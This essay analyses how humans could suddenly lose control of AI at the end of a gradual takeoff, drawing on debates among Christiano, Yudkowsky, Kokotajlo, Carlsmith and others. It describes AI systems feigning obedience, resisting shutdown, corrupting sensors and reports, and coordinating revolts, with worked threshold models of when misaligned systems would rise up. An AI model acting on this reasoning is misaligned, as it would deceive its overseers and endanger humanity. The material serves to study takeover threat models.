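# Sudden loss of control at the end of a gradual AI takeoff

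## What do "gradual" and "sudden" mean in debates about AI takeoff?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Researchers have argued about the shape of that period since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it. The shape matters because it affects how long people would have to notice a dangerous system and respond.

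Humans could lose control within a few days at the end of a gradual takeoff, even if AI systems had improved steadily for years and several companies had always been near the front. Many AI systems might stop doing their jobs at about the same time, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. Or one developer might turn a modest lead into an advantage nobody can resist. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) defends this second possibility at length.

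Both stories usually start from misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers wanted. A customer-service system trained on satisfaction scores might learn to hide a product's faults because customers who don't know about them give better scores. That would be a nuisance, but an influence-seeking system is more worrying because it behaves well only until another course would win it more resources and trust. Such a system managing a company's accounts might report every error for years, because honest reports earn it wider permissions, then start to falsify the books once nobody can take those permissions back. Until then, its conduct would look exactly like an honest system's.

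A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor, human or AI, to take over the world if it chose to. A developer would have one if its systems could disable every rival's computers and weapons before the rivals could respond. A world with one such actor is unipolar. If five developers have comparable systems and each can hold the others in check, the world is multipolar. The textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, treats this "polarity" as separate from the speed of takeoff.

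Last, there is the point of no return, the moment after which humans can no longer regain control, whether or not anyone notices. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, describes it as the day people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it by much. This could come years before any visible milestone. If a government hands its power grid and its army to AI systems it can't replace, the point of no return may be the day of the handover, even if the grid keeps working normally for another three years.

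### One project leaping ahead, or everyone climbing

In the older picture, associated with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one project builds an AI that becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own design. Each improved version is better at making further improvements, a feedback loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion. The AI gains a decisive strategic advantage while the rest of the world looks much as it did a month before.

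Critics found this unrealistic because technologies rarely improve in sudden jumps, and it seemed odd to them that one team should produce more innovations than everybody else combined. Christiano gave the best-known alternative in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, in which progress is continuous, many developers share in it, and weaker AI systems transform the world before very powerful ones arrive. Kokotajlo reports that in 2019 he heard Christiano describe the future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Taken literally, this means a century of industrial change would take one to ten years.

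Christiano also proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% growth a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So even a slow takeoff includes a period of unprecedented growth before growth becomes faster still. The word "complete" is needed because a growing economy that doubles in one year also doubles over any four-year interval containing that year, so every takeoff would otherwise count as slow.

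Christiano argued, roughly, that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the economy and the military balance. Human evolution is the obvious counterexample, since chimpanzees have brains much like ours but no industry. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers optimise for usefulness directly, and whatever engineers optimise for tends to improve smoothly.

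Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in a chat that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published, and he attacked this step hardest. He argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have 10% of the impact, and asked where the earlier company was that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. On chimpanzees, he thought Christiano was explaining away the only known case. In his view, evolution made a fairly small change to an ape brain and got something that could eventually build nuclear plants, so some small changes to a mind have enormous consequences. Their disagreement depends on whether AI development will run into such a change, which neither man had a way to measure. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in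 three.

The test has a weakness because it measures output, which depends on what people do with AI as well as on what AI can do. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until everyone died within seconds. He pointed out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good when the remaining delay is regulatory. If AI improved smoothly for a decade while regulators and habit kept most of it out of the economy, output would barely change. If output then grew explosively, the takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test.

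### Three properties in one word

"Gradual" (or "slow" or "soft", which writers use more or less interchangeably) combines three claims that need not all be true together. The first is that progress is continuous, so no project ever far exceeds what past progress would predict. The second is about how fast takeoff happens in calendar time, and the third is about how many actors have systems near the frontier. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, an attempt to map the disagreement, treats these as separate questions, along with whether AI improving AI produces an intelligence explosion at all.

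"Continuous" has a looser meaning in this debate than in mathematics. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* notes that even the most violent takeoff can be drawn as a continuous function if the time axis is fine enough. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago. One hour before it went critical, there was indeed a pile that was almost critical. People in the debate want to know whether extrapolation would have given them useful warning.

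Continuous progress can also be very quick. In 2014 researchers introduced generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other to produce images, and used them to make blurry black-and-white faces. By late 2018 the faces were close to photographs. Each paper built on the last with small improvements and more computing power, and no single paper made a huge leap.

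Rifles are an example of the opposite combination. They became a little more accurate each decade for many decades, without a breakthrough, and the European states rich enough to manufacture them used them to conquer much of the world. Progress was continuous and slow, but access to rifles was very uneven, which was terrible for the people without them. A large gap in power is therefore not evidence of a jump in technology.

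"Slow" is probably the worst of the available words. Bostrom used it for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, while Christiano applied it to one he expected to take a few years. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* suggests that a smooth takeoff may be faster on average. With smooth progress, AI speeds up AI research from early on and the gains compound, whereas with a jump, nobody puts AI to serious use in AI research until near the end.

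In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of the process, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to being able to do all of them. Conditional on human-level AI arriving by 2100, he puts about 50% on this taking less than three years, 25% on less than one year and 10% on less than three months, though he calls the last figure especially shaky. If he counts from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks instead, the chance of it taking less than three years falls to about 30%, because AI research is likely to be automated first, so the measured period starts earlier. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, from Astral Codex Ten, compares the result to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the one a millimetre away but the slope is still dangerously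 steep.

Measured AI capability is rising quickly, but without an obvious leap on the broad measures. METR, which tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put that length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. The doubling time was 89 days since 2024, compared with more than six months over the whole series since 2019. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index, and in September 2026 it found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress therefore sped up around 2024 and has been fairly steady since. Scores on single tests can change more abruptly. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the best score that the ARC Prize Foundation reported rose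 from 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. METR's measure becomes unreliable above 16 hours because it doesn't have enough long tasks, so a jump beyond that point might not show up on it.

### Three curves

All of this concerns what AI systems can do. A takeoff also changes how much control humans retain and what an onlooker would see. These three things need not follow the same curve over time.

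An onlooker who judges AI by the jobs it has taken could be several years behind on what it can do. *My AI Opinions*, another Astral Codex Ten post, defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them, and gives even odds that the gap will be longer than ten years.

Humans can lose control of AI suddenly even when its capabilities improve smoothly. Yudkowsky's best argument in his exchange with Christiano is about this possibility. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators does nothing suspicious if it wants to avoid being caught. Its successor, perhaps only hours later, can hide everything, so it acts. The ability to conceal improved by only a few percentage points, but the behaviour changed completely because the incentive to act changed all at once.

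The same thing can happen with many systems and ordinary growth rates. Suppose that humans, with every tool they can trust, could defeat a revolt of strength 100 or less. The misaligned, influence-seeking systems in the world start with a combined strength of 10, and this grows by 50% a year:

| Year | Combined strength | Would an order to shut down work? | What an onlooker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
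| 0 | 10 | Yes | Obedience |
| 1 | 15 | Yes | Obedience |
| 2 | 23 | Yes | Obedience |
| 3 | 34 | Yes | Obedience |
| 4 | 51 | Yes | Obedience |
| 5 | 76 | Yes | Obedience |
| 6 | 114 | No | Revolt |

While the systems' strength is below 100, a revolt would fail and the rebels would lose everything, so all the systems obey, even when humans tell them to switch off. Their strength grows by 3.4% every month and passes 100 after about 5.7 years. Growth is no faster in the month before that, but by the end of the month humans can no longer enforce an order to shut down. If the systems wait for a safety margin and revolt at year six, they carry out every order until then, so an onlooker doesn't notice the change.

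The point of no return may come even earlier. Suppose hospitals and power grids run on these systems, and replacing the systems takes a year, during which the systems' strength keeps growing on schedule. Humans would then have to start replacing them by about year 4.7, when the combined strength is 67 and an order to shut down would still work.

Control was slipping all along, since the margin between the two sides shrank from 90 to 24 over the first five years. Anyone able to measure that margin would see the loss of control coming. *Continuity Assumptions* argues, more hopefully, that when progress is continuous, overseers can notice that a critical variable is changing faster, and slow down or stop. But to measure this margin, they would need to know which systems are misaligned, and before the revolt the misaligned systems behave like the others.

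The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the systems know their combined strength to within a few percent and that they all act together. Both assumptions are far from obvious. If the systems misjudged their strength or failed to coordinate, some would revolt too early and lose, and the onlooker's column would look quite different.

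## How could many AI systems turn against human control at the same time?

The revolt in that example takes place in a world full of AI systems that obey only while obedience pays. Nobody would build such a world on purpose. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, explained how people might build it anyway. In Part I of the essay, societies chase goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or reported crime, and slowly lose the ability to steer. Part II is about a sudden ending, and its argument runs roughly like this:

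1. Developers train AI systems by trying out huge numbers of policies (ways of choosing actions) and keeping those that perform well.
2. Some policies seek influence, and these perform well too, because good performance is how a system gets influence.
3. Tests for good behaviour reward systems that seem harmless, whether or not they are.
4. As AI outgrows human understanding, other AI systems take over the job of catching the bad ones, and the same pressures shape them.
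5. People hand over more and more work, until they could no longer recover if many systems failed at once.
6. From then on, an influence-seeking system may gain more by breaking the rules than by keeping them.
7. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack brings on the collapse.

Some of these steps are much weaker than others.

### Why training might favour influence-seekers

A training score records what a system did, not why. The account-keeping system described earlier, which reports every error only because honesty earns it wider permissions, would get the same perfect score as an honest one, so the score gives developers no reason to prefer the honest one.

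Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often the dishonest kind would turn up. He worried because a great many different goals would lead a capable system to seek influence, while only a narrow range of goals would match what its developers intended. This argument is weak on its own because training doesn't pick policies at random. It changes a working policy a little at a time. Christiano found that somewhat reassuring, because a system might learn roughly the right goal before it was clever enough for scheming to help its score. But if its goal is still slightly wrong once it is that clever, understanding the goal better or seeking influence a bit more would raise its score equally well. Christiano concluded that it was very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers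 tried hard to prevent it.

John Maxwell objected in the comments that an AI system playing a boat-racing game had learned to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. If seeking influence comes so naturally, he asked, why didn't the system finish the race to win its operators' trust, so that it could collect power-ups for ever? Christiano replied that he was mainly worried about selection inside the training process, which acts on whatever behaviour arises by chance, rather than about a system reasoning its way from a goal to influence. Still, the boat-racing system knew nothing about operators or trust, so it couldn't have schemed to win them over. This step of the argument assumes systems that understand the world outside their task and have some way to act on it, because influence-seeking helps only those systems.

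Tests would catch some of these systems. Suppose developers test 1,000 systems, 100 of which seek influence, and 90 of those misbehave during the test. Removing those 90 would reduce the share of influence-seekers from 10% to about 1%. But the remaining ten can pass the test, so repeating it would find nothing, and people may give the systems more power because of the clean result.

Retraining the 90 instead of throwing them out could be worse. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Christiano (2023) said that a system that gets a low score for misbehaving may learn to behave, or it may learn to misbehave only where humans won't find out. Either lesson would end the low scores, and he said it was unclear which one training would teach. Much of the argument depends on this empirical question. If training reliably taught systems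 to behave, there would be few influence-seekers left for the later steps of the argument to apply to.

### Who would catch them?

Christiano thinks attempts to suppress influence-seeking, which he calls "immune systems", work only while the defender has some advantage in knowledge. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, people can't be the defenders.

In the talk, Christiano described a world in which AI systems design and run factories, write most code, handle complicated litigation, do most trading and would fight any war. Very few humans in that world understand the most important fields. Because people can no longer judge an AI system's decisions, they train it based on results, much as a breeder picks the fittest animal without knowing how it makes decisions. When an AI system does something wrong, it is usually another AI system that notices.

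He didn't think this was bad in itself. In hopeful stories about the future, good AI also keeps bad AI in check. His argument also requires that the AIs doing the checking have the same flaw as the AIs they check. If a bank uses one copy of a model to keep the accounts and another to look for fraud, any flaw in the first is probably also in the second. The market might well end up relying on copies of a few models. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three of their smartest AIs, about ten minds will decide almost everything.

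People might avoid the problem by using a weaker guard that they have good reason to trust and giving it better information, such as details of what happens inside the stronger system. The guard would then have the knowledge advantage Christiano asks for without being smarter. He doesn't show that every such arrangement would fail, so the fourth step is a warning about a likely mistake, not proof that it's unavoidable.

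### The incentives change

Influence-seeking AI systems that survived training, tests and guards would still have a reason to behave, because they'd lose everything in a failed revolt. Christiano argued that this reason disappears once people couldn't recover from a correlated automation failure. The systems would then care more about how much they control after such a failure than about their standing in the existing order.

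Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, wasn't convinced. He argued in the comments that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose, so they ought to police each other and make catastrophes less likely. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, suggested some reasons why they might risk a catastrophe anyway. Humans might otherwise organise and take back the systems' influence. A catastrophe would also give the systems a chance to seize resources that humans own, and frightened people might hand them even more power in the hope of ending the crisis.

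A small calculation shows how much depends on the first of these. Say an AI system runs a shipping company and controls 2 units of resources. If it joins a revolt, it ends up with 10 units if the revolt succeeds and nothing if it fails. On average it gains by joining if the chance of success is above 20%. Now suppose there's a 50% chance that the company will soon replace it with a newer model. Obeying then leaves it with only 1 unit on average, so it gains by joining if the chance of success is above 10%. Ordinary upgrades could therefore make a revolt more attractive. The calculation assumes that the system cares only about averages. A cautious system would need better odds, and Ngo listed attitude to risk among his reasons for being uncertain about the whole scenario.

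The collapse would probably come during a war or some other emergency, because that's when people would first be unable to recover. In the earlier example, the systems could win once their strength passed 100, after about 5.7 years. If a war ties up half of humanity's strength at the end of year four, the systems need a strength of only 50 to win, and they already have 51. The war brings the revolt forward by about twenty months, to a time when an order to shut down would still have worked a week before the war began.

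### Accident, coup or ignored order

Christiano's essay describes two ways this could end, a chain of accidents and a deliberate seizure of power, without separating them. It then adds a third, less dramatic way.

Suppose a cyberattack closes a large port. The delivery-planning software was trained only on normal weeks, so it sends thousands of lorries to the wrong places, and shops run short. The pricing software fails because its training data included no panic buying, and the power company's forecasts go wrong because factories have stopped. Each system still has the same goals, but the failures around it have pushed it outside the conditions it was trained in, and its own failure then does the same to others. People would fail too, out of fear or because their usual incentives had broken down.

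An accidental cascade like this could kill an enormous number of people, but no AI system would be trying to prevent repairs. Christiano says the key difference between his scenario and an ordinary accident is that his leaves behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably can't get rid of. When an audience member at the 2023 talk suggested that losing the power grid would already kill a large fraction of humanity, Christiano answered that a large fraction was "maybe small potatoes". He was talking about losing control of the future for good. By that standard, a cascade without influence-seeking systems is a recoverable disaster.

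In a joint defection, the systems stop serving humans because each expects enough others to do the same. Kokotajlo takes Christiano's phrase "correlated automation failure" to mean something like a coup, and Christiano made a similar comparison in the talk. He described two situations that could each be stable. In one, every AI system behaves because the others would crush a rebel. In the other, no system fears the rest because they are all rebelling too. A war might move the world from the first situation to the second. A few early rebels might also do it, because a takeover looks more likely to the remaining systems as events get stranger. (Whether AI systems could coordinate like this is a separate question.) To an engineer in the first hour, a revolt that spreads this way might look just like the trouble at the port until she tried to fix it.

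The third ending doesn't require a visible catastrophe. Military leaders give an order and nothing happens. They panic and respond forcefully, but their response depends on the same automated institutions. Suppose a general orders drones to land and they stay in the air. He sends soldiers to cut off the control centre, but one AI system schedules their transport and another carries his messages. He still has formal authority but controls nothing. He may have lost control a year earlier without noticing, because he hadn't yet given an order that the systems would disobey.

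Carl Shulman, who also writes on AI risk, complained in the comments under *What failure looks like* that passages like this one mislead readers. A Vox article had described the essay as a story about human irrelevance and social breakdown, without robot armies. Shulman thought this was a misunderstanding, because AI systems in conflict with humanity end up with military force that humans can't overcome. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important aspect of Part II and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he stood by the ignored order. He also expected the failure to come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to lose than in a clean war. If he's right, whether machines could beat us in battle is too strict a test of the danger.

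### Systems that only want good reports

The second route to a sudden ending requires no hidden ambitions. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is about systems that do exactly what their training rewards, which is to make things look good to the people who check. ("Outer" alignment is the problem of rewarding the right thing in the first place.)

The story begins with a boom in which AI systems build factories, solar farms and new AI systems, and soon people can judge the systems only by results. In one early scandal, an AI financial adviser puts its client's savings in a Ponzi scheme because the balance goes up. In another, a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications so that everything still looks fine.

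People respond sensibly to each of these problems. They heavily penalize any system whose fraud is later discovered, so systems learn to avoid anything that might be discovered. They audit the auditors, and where one camera could be tampered with, they add a hundred more. These fixes work very well. Cities are safe, people are healthier, and life is improving by every measure. For a while, people still understand the machinery well enough to shut it down. But a country that shut its machinery down alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this. Christiano compares the situation to a train that is already going too fast to jump off and is still accelerating.

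Eventually, machines have built most of the sensors, communications and accountability systems, all to ensure that no trouble is ever reported. By their measure, nothing has gone wrong as long as there are no such reports, and the surest way to prevent them is to control the reporting. So the machines disable or corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres, and permanently replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

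In his talk, Christiano said he didn't expect AI systems to progress steadily from small cheating to large. A system might flatter the human who grades it, write code that fools a simple test, forge the logs, or take over a server so that nobody can investigate afterwards. But each of these is a mistake for the system if humans discover it and mark it down, which they can always do unless they have lost the power to grade the system. He therefore expected systems to make some early mistakes, and then either become honest or wait for a chance to cheat in a way that humans could never penalize. That chance arrives for all of them at once, because it depends on how much power humans have left.

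Christiano wrote that alignment is harder, society more competent, and the outcome worse in his 2021 story than he expects, so he didn't offer it as a forecast. He guessed that it falls around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. In the same 2019 comments to Shulman, he had said that most plausible ways of corrupting sensors pass through intermediate stages, where a weaker AI could spot the signs and give a low reward. This is a good objection to his own later story, and it fails only if the weaker AI also can't follow what's happening or has learned to report that all is well.

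Some evidence supports the start of Christiano's story. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI systems that try to appear successful on tasks that are hard to check, and attributes this mainly to how developers grade such tasks during training. Teaching the systems a good character hasn't fixed this in practice. On the tasks that are hardest to check, such as conceptual writing, the systems barely seem to try and often come across as bluffing. Bluffing in an essay is very far from seizing a data centre, but it has the same cause as the behaviour in Christiano's story, where systems learn from people who can reward only what they can see.

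### What would recovery take?

Both routes depend on people being unable to recover, which is the target of Ngo's most damaging criticism. When he later returned to the 2019 essay for examples to quote, he found it "all very vague" and became less confident in the scenario. The essay's description of cascading failures didn't explain what the automated systems would be doing, or distinguish recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones. He also found it unclear whether AI systems would need to control armies or only basic infrastructure, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop humans from defeating them one at a time.

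A hypothetical example illustrates the idea of a recovery threshold. A country has ten regional power grids, all run by AI. Its human engineers can restart grids by hand, but only one a week, and each region has enough stored fuel, food and water for three weeks. If one grid fails, its region loses power for a week. If three fail together, the engineers restart the last one just as its region's supplies run out. If all ten fail, seven regions run out of supplies before the engineers reach them. The country can therefore recover from at most three simultaneous failures.

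The threshold can also change while AI stays the same. If half the engineers retire and nobody replaces them, a restart takes two weeks, and the country can save only one region in time.

Switching the systems off deliberately runs into the same problem. If the government discovers that all ten are misaligned and shuts them all down the same day, it causes the disaster it feared. With the full team of engineers, it could safely replace one a week. But the last system would then have nine weeks' notice, which is very dangerous if the systems care about being replaced. Defence systems are even harder to replace, because a country that disabled its air defences for a few weeks could be attacked in the meantime.

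AI systems have needs of their own. They run on electricity and cooling, and on chips that wear out and come from some of the most complicated factories in the world. If people stopped maintaining all this tomorrow, the AI systems would stop as well. So there are really two thresholds, one for when people can no longer do without AI and another for when AI can do without people, and either might come first:

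| | AI systems still need people | AI systems can do without people |
|---|---|---|
| **People can do without AI** | People can switch the systems off at a bearable cost | People survive a switch-off, but the systems may be able to resist it |
| **People can't do without AI** | Each side can ruin the other | People have nothing left to bargain with |

Kokotajlo expects the situation in the right-hand column, and says that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans". Doing without humans would require robots that can mine, build and repair, as well as clever software. But AI systems could cause an unrecoverable catastrophe before such robots exist, because they could rely on people's work without their consent. For example, the technicians who run a data centre don't have to know who is really paying them. In the bottom left of the table, AI systems would destroy themselves if their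 revolt wrecked the economy, but they could survive a quiet revolt that kept everybody at work, so a bloodless takeover becomes possible earlier than a violent one.

Shulman had already partly answered Ngo on armies. However the takeover starts, he said, it ends with AI in control of the means of coercive force. AI systems could start earlier because humanity isn't united, but that division might also save part of humanity. Shulman imagined a patchwork in which AI systems take over the United States and China, while Japan's AI and robot army stay under human control. *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* makes a related criticism of an argument by Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk. In Karnofsky's argument, hundreds of millions of AIs doing research turn on their employer. The paper tentatively concludes that this leaves out geopolitics and how messy events would probably be. A government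 whose systems revolt might get help from a neighbour whose systems haven't, or the neighbour might invade.

Christiano's later work answers some of the rest. The 2021 story describes what the machines are doing in detail, down to the drones and the auditors, and it includes a stage at which people could still shut everything down but aren't willing to accept the losses. In the 2023 talk, Christiano addressed cooperation in general terms, saying that the easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer systems have to start one. He also made a rare concrete judgement, that if every system trained with deep learning had turned on humanity that day, people would probably have been OK, though it would depend on how cleverly the systems went about it. He gave the talk in February 2023, the month before GPT-4 came out, so that judgement is weak evidence about 2026.

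He expects people to cross the line even if all goes well. In his optimistic futures, AI systems acting together could still take over, but people have waited until they're confident that the systems wouldn't try. He doesn't provide a way to tell how close the line is, though parts of that seem measurable. The country with ten grids could run one of them by hand for a week every year to see whether its engineers still know how. The drill would show how dependent the country had become, but it wouldn't show what the systems would do in a real switch-off.

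## Why would the systems act together rather than one by one?

Ngo objected to Christiano that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose. He compared a mass betrayal by AI systems to every world leader launching a coup at the same moment. Humanity might not recover, but that doesn't make such coups likely, because the leaders would first have to agree on a plan and find some way to hold one another to it afterwards. In Ngo's view, AI systems would need much the same agreement and enforcement.

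Wei Dai replied with the example of China's warlord era. For a dozen or so years after 1916, military commanders across the country made themselves rulers of whatever territory their troops held, without any especially strong agreement among themselves. Wei Dai suggested that today's leaders hold back for a different reason. Most of them, especially in rich democracies, couldn't do anything after a coup that they'd value more than the power they already have. An AI system with strange goals might be able to think of many such things.

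Ngo answered that the key issue was coordination. The systems that could cause a catastrophe and benefit from it would have to work together while other systems opposed them. Ngo thought this would be hard if each had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

China gives both of them some support. The commanders broke up the state without plotting together, but it took years, and they spent much of that time fighting each other. A sudden ending requires many systems to act within the same few days, so something has to cause that shared timing.

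### A coalition or a crowd

Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, separates several cases that this exchange ran together. He describes four ways in which AI agents could have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity:

| Carlsmith's term | Who could take over | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without help from other AI agents | Keeping the rest of the world strong compared with any single agent |
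| Coordination | A set of agents that are able to work together and would succeed if they did | Relying less on AI agents as guards, and keeping agents unable to coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | A set of agents whose separate grabs for power, within a short time, would disempower nearly all humans | Very little, because the agents don't need to coordinate |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a longer time | Noticing and correcting each grab before the next one |

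Carlsmith admits that the last two stretch the term, since agents that act separately don't have a common strategy.

The answer depends largely on what counts as one agent. Carlsmith roughly treats a group of AI instances as a single agent if they share a causal history and work towards the same outcome in the world. A million copies of a model that all want the same company to dominate the world would therefore be one agent, and if they seized power he would call it a unilateral takeover. If each copy instead wanted its own data centre, they would be a million agents with a coordination problem, though their revolt might look the same to the people losing control.

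Carlsmith thinks people should try to make sure that no single AI agent could ever take over, and that they might succeed. Like Christiano, he expects they would probably need other AI agents as guards. Humans and simpler software could do some of the guarding, but the more of it AI agents do, the more likely it is that the guards and the agent they watch could take over together. They might still be unable to coordinate, for instance if the guards can't talk to that agent without being monitored. Carlsmith nevertheless expects that some set of agents will eventually be in a position to take over together if AI development continues unabated.

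Separate grabs for power are a different problem because cutting off communication doesn't stop them. For example, one AI might escape from a laboratory and start taking over servers, and a second AI might later do the same in another country. People may have dealt with the first by then if the escapes are six months apart, but they may not have if the gap is only a few days.

Many agents are very unlikely to pick the same moment by chance, but a single event could lead them to act at once. A war could improve all their prospects in the same week, and so could the first escape by one of them. The escape might cause enough chaos to help the others, or they might act before it fails because its failure could leave them worse off. Some might join just to get a share of the spoils. It would then be hard to say whether the takeover was coordinated.

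One commenter under the essay thought this kind of reasoning was nearly worthless without careful study of real systems. The commenter wrote that someone decades ago might have expected a phone assistant that everyone relies on for directions to be a dangerous AI, but nobody worries that Siri will suddenly send us all the wrong way. The demand for evidence is reasonable, but Siri is a poor counterexample because the argument is about agents that have something to gain from a revolt and can carry one out.

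### How a crowd tips

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains how one person's action can set off everyone else's. In its main example, a riot, each person has a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must join before that person does. Joining gets safer as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any particular rioter. A person's threshold is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the downsides.

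Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by another person with threshold 2, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody follows because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. Two almost identical crowds can therefore produce very different numbers of rioters, in this case 100 and one.

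*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition. For a riot to reach everyone, more than L people must have a threshold of L or less at every size L that the riot passes through. The second crowd fails at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less. The paper also describes a crowd in which everybody has a threshold of 1. They all badly want to riot, but none of them does, because nobody will go first.

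The most worrying crowd of AI systems is one where each would revolt as soon as one other did. A hundred such systems would obey every order, because none would revolt first. Granovetter warned that it's hazardous to infer people's dispositions from what a crowd does, and it's even more hazardous with AI systems that are trying to look loyal.

His model also helps explain how slow change can produce a sudden switch. A very large number of AI systems might have thresholds that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. As people come to depend on the systems, a revolt gets safer and the average threshold drifts down. When the average system is waiting for 30% of the others to revolt, only about 0.1% do. When the average is 25%, 0.8% revolt, and when it is 22%, 2.7% do. When it falls just one more point, to 21%, they all revolt. Above about 21.5%, each wave of rebels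 attracts a smaller wave until the revolt dies out, whereas below that level the revolt keeps spreading.

Even then, the systems would join slowly at first. If they reconsidered once an hour, about 10% would have joined after twelve hours, and the rest would join in the next four.

Granovetter's missing person matters so much only because everyone in his example follows their threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko let people make mistakes, so that some join too early and others fail to join or drop out. At the lower of their two main error levels, someone who needs to see two rioters but sees only one still has a 45% chance of joining. The stalled crowd has two such people, and others who are only slightly more cautious, so the riot will probably grow beyond the first rioter. They also found that random early joiners can start a cascade in a group that has too few instigators, and that such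 effects are much stronger in larger groups.

This would be bad in a world with millions of AI systems. But neither model includes police who arrest the first rioter before anyone else sees the broken window. Human overseers would try to do roughly the same with the first AI system that acts.

### What would a system have to believe?

A threshold depends on what a system stands to gain or lose. In an illustrative case, a misaligned system gets 0.3 if it keeps cooperating with humans, 1 if it joins a revolt that succeeds and 0 if it joins one that fails. A revolt succeeds with a probability of 0.8 if enough systems join, and otherwise it always fails. If the system puts the chance of enough others joining at p, then joining is worth 0.8p on average, which is more than 0.3 when p is above 0.375.

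As in Christiano's talk, there are two stable outcomes. If every system thinks p is 10%, joining is worth only 0.08, so they all stay loyal and their doubts prove correct. If every system thinks p is 90%, joining is worth 0.72, so they all revolt and are again proved correct. The systems want the same things in both cases. The economist Thomas Schelling found that critical-mass situations can have several stable outcomes, and *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists bank runs among the examples. Depositors leave their money in the bank until they expect everyone else to withdraw, and then they all withdraw at once.

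Small changes in circumstances can alter how confident a system must be before it joins:

| Situation | Joining pays if the chance of enough others joining is |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | Above 37.5% |
| A newer model may soon replace the system, so cooperating is worth 0.15 | Above 19% |
| A war raises a joint revolt's chance of success to 0.95 | Above 32% |
| Humans reward loyal systems, so cooperating is worth 0.6 | Above 75% |
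| Better defences cut a joint revolt's chance of success to 0.25 | Never high enough |

If every system has estimated p at 35% for years, they all stay loyal under the original numbers and all revolt when the war breaks out. In peacetime, news that raised their estimate to 40% could have the same effect.

The example assumes that a loyal system keeps its 0.3 even if the revolt succeeds. If the winners shared everything with the loyal systems too, each system would do better to let the others take the risk, and no revolt would start. If the winners destroyed every system that hadn't helped, joining would be better than staying loyal when p was above about 29%. So rebels would want to know how the others would behave after winning, which is why Ngo asked about commitments that would still hold after the catastrophe.

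Military coups are a fairly close human parallel. Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. It finds that a coup's success correlates strongly with the plotters' ability to look in control and certain to win. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that appearances matter so much because officers on the ground can't easily tell whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

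Plotters therefore bluff by trying to convince senior officers that most of the army has already joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to a review of the book in Australian Outlook. They want everyone to believe that p is 90% when few officers have joined. The review also reports that coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. This makes sense, since a general can summon the other commanders and tell them the coup has already succeeded, while a sergeant has to capture a radio station and can't be sure the commanders will hear the broadcast.

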